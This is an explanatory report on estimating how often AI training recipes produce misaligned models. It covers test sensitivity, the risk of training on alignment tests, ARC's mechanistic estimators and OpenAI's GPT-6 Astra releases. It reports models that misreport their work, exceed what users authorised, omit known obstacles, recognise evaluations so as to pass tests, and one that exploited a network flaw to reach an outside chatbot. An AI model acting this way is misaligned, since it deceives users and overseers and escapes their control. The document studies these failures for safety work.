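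The developer sees the same test result in every row, but a passing model is almost certainly safe in the first row and certainly unsafe in the last. Someone who inspects a single model therefore still needs an estimate of the share of the recipe's training runs that produce safe models.

Developers usually don't know how often a recipe produces a misaligned model, but the number of runs they discard is evidence about it. Suppose a recipe is equally likely to produce a misaligned model on 5% of seeds or on all of them. If the first run passes, the model has about an 11% chance of being misaligned. If the first run fails and the second passes, the chance is about 43%. If three runs fail before the fourth passes, it is about 97%, because three failures in a row are far more likely if every seed produces a misaligned model.

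A comment on *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott's post, makes this point in general terms, arguing that each failure should lower the developer's estimate of how often the ideas work, provided the test is any good. The commenter also doubts that the ideas on such a list would succeed or fail independently, because they come from the same community. Another commenter raised the same worry with MacDermott, expecting most ideas to work if alignment is easy and almost none to work if it is hard. MacDermott agreed that testing helps only when some ideas work and others don't, but doubted that everything would work even if alignment were easy.

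MacDermott also accepts that testing helps little when aligned models are rare and the test is weak. If 1% of models are aligned and they are only twice as likely to pass as misaligned ones, a passing model has about a 2% chance of being aligned.

All these figures depend on the test's sensitivity, which is the share of misaligned models it catches. *Calibrating alignment evals* compares a 97% pass rate on a test with 60% sensitivity to the same pass rate on a test with 99% sensitivity. If 97% is the share of a recipe's runs that pass, and good models always pass, then 2.1% of the passing models are misaligned at 60% sensitivity and 0.03% at 99%. Researchers can measure sensitivity by training models to be misaligned on purpose and counting how many the test catches. But a test might catch a defect that researchers planted and still miss one that arises by accident.

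### Changing the recipe until the tests pass

Instead of discarding models that fail the test, the developer could penalise failure in the training objective. MacDermott thinks this would be a mistake if a misaligned model could pass after a small change to its weights. Training would then make misaligned models undetectable without making them less common. In the row with p = 0.9, about 90% of passing models would be misaligned, rather than 50%.

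In his analogy, two people each want to give £1 million to a French speaker. Alice asks strangers to translate a sentence and gives the money to the first who can, which works well. Bob puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, so the first passer-by looks up the translation, and Bob learns nothing about whether that person speaks French.

*When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* argues that training on a test can still be worthwhile, depending on how the training changes both the share of misaligned models and the test's ability to detect them. For example, if a model acquires stable values early, training a weak model to pass the test might give it good values before it is clever enough to fake them. This benefit can outweigh the damage to the test.

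If half of a recipe's runs pass the test (p = 0.5) and changing the recipe could have either of two effects, the developer cannot tell from the pass rate which one has happened.

| | Share of misaligned runs | Misaligned models that pass | Good models that pass | Share of runs that pass | Passing models that are misaligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original recipe | 50% | 10% | 90% | 50% | 10% |
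| The change makes models better | 5% | 10% | 90% | 86% | 0.6% |
| The change makes the test worse | 50% | 82% | 90% | 86% | 48% |

Both changes raise the pass rate from 50% to 86%, but one makes a passing model about 17 times safer and the other makes it nearly five times more dangerous.

Developers can cause a milder version of this problem without training on the test. If they adjust the data or rewards after each failure and stop when a model passes, they are using the test to choose the recipe. MacDermott notes that people who tune ordinary machine-learning systems this way sometimes find settings that suit the test better than the task, though much less often than when they train on the test directly. The risk grows with the number of attempts. If every version of a recipe produces only misaligned models, and each model has an independent 10% chance of passing, a developer who tries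 twenty versions has an 88% chance of seeing at least one pass.

The earlier runs may also be weak evidence about the new recipe, since path dependence can give a small change to the procedure large effects. The developer needs a new distribution forecast each time the recipe changes.

A developer can keep a second test in reserve and use it only once, on the final model. If a model must pass three independent tests, each with the error rates above, the share of misaligned models among those that pass is about 1.2% when p = 0.9, compared with 50% for one test. But a misaligned model that recognises when it is being tested might pass all three, so the tests would not be independent. And if every run produces a misaligned model, every model that passes is misaligned, however many tests the developer uses.

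Failed runs are most useful for comparing recipes. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy* recommends using good tests on throwaway runs to identify bad ideas, instead of repeating a poor recipe until a model passes. Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral* likewise suggests improving training methods by iterating against a detector, which is more useful the harder the detector is to fool. In both cases the goal is to find a recipe with a low p, which requires a distribution forecast.

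### A share of one in a million

Some outcomes would be so bad that even one run in a million would be too many. By the 3/n rule, a developer would need about three million runs without such an outcome to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below that. At $200 million each, those runs would cost $600 trillion, several times the world's annual economic output.

If the test also wrongly fails 10% of good models, three million runs would produce about 300,000 false alarms, and a developer would have to find the two or three real cases among them.

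A developer can afford to train at most ten large models. If none of the ten produces the harmful outcome, the developer can conclude only that the share of the recipe's runs that would produce it is probably below 26%. Confidence in a rate like one in a million has to come mainly from an argument about the recipe, such as a proof that every seed reaches the same solution. Without such an argument, the developer needs containment that makes the outcome less harmful when it occurs.

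By contrast, a developer can easily test one finished model on three million inputs. If it never does anything catastrophic, its rate of catastrophic behavior on inputs of that kind is probably below one in a million. But this rate is a share of inputs for one model and doesn't measure the share of training runs that would produce a catastrophic model. It also covers only situations that resemble the tests, so a model that misbehaves only when it has a real opportunity to escape could pass all three million.

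### Understanding how data shape models

Developers align models mainly by choosing what to train on. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want a theory of data to come first, because developers don't know how changing the data will change a model's behaviour in new situations. Since the data are part of the training recipe, knowing this would help most with choosing a recipe.

They illustrate the danger with a result from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics that deals with models, such as neural networks, in which many weight settings can be equally good. Suppose that training could end in a simple, misaligned solution or a complicated, intended one that fits the data slightly better. Let ΔL be the difference in average loss between them and Δλ the difference in complexity. For a learner that follows Bayes' rule exactly and has seen n examples,

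ln(odds of the simple solution against the intended one) ≈ Δλ ln n − ΔL n.

The loss term grows faster with n than the complexity term, so the simple solution may be favoured at first but not later. With a loss difference of 0.001 and a complexity difference of 50, the simple solution is favoured until about 670,000 examples. A developer who stopped before that point could get a misaligned model even though the data specified the right behaviour perfectly.

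The formula puts the odds in favour of the simple solution at about 10²⁸ to one by 600,000 examples. Each outcome has a chance between 5% and 95% only within about 3,000 examples of the crossover. Outside that range, the theory predicts the same outcome for nearly every run at a given number of examples, so a distribution forecast would also be a single-run forecast.

Those odds apply to the idealised learner and leave out smaller terms. The real runs that split into clusters also show that outcomes can be mixed. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment in which small transformers first approached a simple solution and later moved to a more complicated one, which fits the order in the formula. But in that experiment the simple solution generalised, and the later one relied on memorisation.

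Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues use the history of steam engines to answer the objection that trial and error has worked well so far. Engineers built the engines by tinkering, but as pressures and temperatures rose, fatal accidents led governments to investigate, and safety came to depend on thermodynamics. This history supports their claim that theory becomes more important as a technology moves into unfamiliar conditions. But the theory arrived after many engines had failed, so the precedent is not reassuring if a single failure could be catastrophic.

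Others object that the understanding Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues want is out of reach. The group points to methods that have found interpretable features in large language models, but admits that the degree of understanding needed for safety may be unattainable. Their research programme also has to cover reinforcement learning, in which the model affects its own data. They do not forecast the share of runs that go wrong under any actual recipe.

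### Estimating how often one network will fail

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to calculate how often a particular network would do something catastrophic. Mike, an ARC researcher, describes the plan in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), speaking for himself and not for the organisation. Researchers would record each new piece of structure that appears in a model's weights during training. An algorithm called an estimator would use those records, the weights and a description of the inputs the model will receive to calculate the chance of catastrophic behaviour. The developers would then train the model until the estimate was acceptably small.

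The estimator has to be "mechanistic", which Mike admits ARC cannot define exactly. Its main rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. Mike's example is estimating what fraction of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check a million of them and find that 50.5% do. Ordinary sampling would give an estimate of 50.5% for all the numbers. A mechanistic estimator starts from a reason to expect 50% and treats the unchecked numbers as separate coin flips. The million checked numbers are only about a thousandth of the total, so the estimate rises to 50.0005%.

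Such caution matters when a model might be deceptive. If a model behaves well on every test, a sampling estimator will put its failure rate near zero. A mechanistic estimator would predict good behaviour on untested inputs only if the model's weights supported that prediction. ARC therefore hopes to use mechanistic estimators to detect catastrophic behaviour that never appears in testing.

One of ARC's best results so far is an estimator for the average output of plain layered networks on random inputs. It summarises the distribution of signals in each layer with a few numbers, such as the mean and variance, and uses them to calculate the distribution in the next layer. Averaged over networks with random weights, it matches the accuracy of sampling with less computation. Training gives weights a lot of structure, so a trained network is far from typical of these random networks.

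ARC plans to give the estimator information about that structure, but this part of the plan is much less advanced. Mike writes that ARC does not fully understand a single non-trivial example, and that continued failure on simple cases would be "a huge red flag". ARC has also done very little concrete work on realistic inputs.

Watching the training matters because the finished network may be impossible to analyse. Most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that no efficient observer can learn anything from its code except what it does on each input. If a model's weights were scrambled this way, no one could analyse the finished network, but someone who had watched training might have seen each part appear.

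Mike gives the example of AlphaZero. The rules of its games, the learning algorithm and a random seed are enough to reproduce its network, so together they are a very short description of it, but using that description takes a whole training run. ARC is looking for longer descriptions that take less time to use. Wolfram's irreducibility would mean that some networks have no description that saves much time.

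If the plan worked, it would support the release decision directly and make the recipe's share much less important. The plan requires watching the run, so it is neither of the two forecasts made before training. Its last step is still a difficulty, because developers train the model against the estimate, which is the kind of training MacDermott warns about. ARC intends the estimator to be robust even against a model that training has pushed to fool it, but so far it has no such estimator for trained networks.

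### Testing the finished model

The most practical view is that developers don't need a theory of training if they test each model well and release only those that pass. Each release decision concerns one model, which developers can test directly, whereas theories of training cannot yet predict what goal a model will learn. Tests can also imitate real use. In its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI forecast misaligned behaviour by simulating the model's deployment on the company's internal coding work.

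OpenAI comes close to this view in *Managing frontier AI risk*, though it does not claim that testing alone is enough. It evaluates both the model and its safeguards at each stage and requires a safety review before a model advances. It also uses several layers of protection, so that one failure need not lead to harm, and now asks for stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. OpenAI says these requirements slow its releases but give it "greater confidence to safely move forward".

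Six days after publishing the GPT-6 Astra card, OpenAI added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable across settings. It advised readers to consider the results alongside the model's remaining failures, the limits of monitoring and signs that the model recognised when it was being evaluated.

Recognising a test could help a misaligned model pass it. If misaligned models pass 50% of the time instead of 10%, the chance that a passing model is misaligned rises from 0.6% to 2.8% for the recipe with p = 0.05, and from 10% to 36% for the recipe with p = 0.5. GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, showed more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra did. The blogger thezvi writes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that similar test scores for successive models may mean that safety is getting worse, since he expects tests to become more misleading over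 time. OpenAI's layered approach helps because containment and monitoring still work, to some extent, on a misaligned model that has passed the tests.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026), in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, reports that the model showed more deceptive behaviour than its predecessor in internal tests. It sometimes gave inaccurate accounts of what it had done, and it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking with them. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it "didn't quite meet the bar" on either count.

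For that decision, OpenAI needed only information about the one finished model. The share of seeds that would have given the same result became relevant when the company had to choose whether to repeat the same training, change it, or start over.

OpenAI chose to change the training recipe. According to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*, the company will keep the same base model for later versions of GPT-6, investigate the cause of the problems and use reinforcement learning that rewards the correct behaviour. This suggests that OpenAI blames the later stages of training more than the base model, and the recipe more than an unlucky seed. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its authorised scope and avoiding "laziness" when a task gets hard. If training rewarded persistence too strongly, many seeds might have produced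 the same fault.

One failed run is only modest evidence for this. Suppose a recipe goes wrong on either 5% or 50% of seeds, and the two rates are equally likely. A failure on the 90% test raises the chance that the higher rate is the true one from 50% to about 78%, but it doesn't show whether the next seed would fail too. To find out, OpenAI could repeat the last stage of training several times with different seeds, though that would sample only that stage's randomness.

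The outcome class also depends partly on where the developer sets the boundary between classes. A model that misreports its actions slightly more often than its predecessor is not necessarily a different kind of model. Two runs that differ only a little could fall on opposite sides of OpenAI's standard.

GPT-6.1 Terra, a cheaper model that OpenAI released in October, provides some further evidence. Help Net Security's *GPT-6.1 Terra meets OpenAI's Critical cyber threshold* (2026) reports that it is more likely than GPT-5.6 Terra to stay within scope and to be honest about limitations and obstacles. The two 6.1 models may have had quite different training recipes, so Terra's better behaviour doesn't show that GPT-6.1 Astra was unlucky with its seed.

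OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, nearly two months after the cancellation, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). It scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. OpenAI is investigating why, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

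The fault resembles GPT-6.1 Astra's inaccurate accounts of its actions, so the cause may lie in something the recipes share, such as their rewards or data. Two models are too few to be confident of this. The comparison is with GPT-6 Astra rather than the cancelled model, so we also can't tell from it how much the fault has diminished since September.

Around the same time, OpenAI paused the training of its most powerful models after one of them exploited a flaw in its network settings to reach an outside chatbot. The Korea Times' *OpenAI scraps release of new model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model was not GPT-6.1 Astra, so the incident does not count as evidence about this recipe.

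OpenAI announced this cancellation, but a company could discard a model without telling anyone. If companies announced only the models that passed, outsiders could not tell from the announcements what share of runs went bad. In the earlier example of a recipe that goes wrong on either 5% or 100% of seeds, a model that passes on the first attempt is misaligned about 11% of the time, while one that passes after three discarded runs is misaligned about 97% of the time. A regulator who sees only the final test result cannot tell these two models apart.
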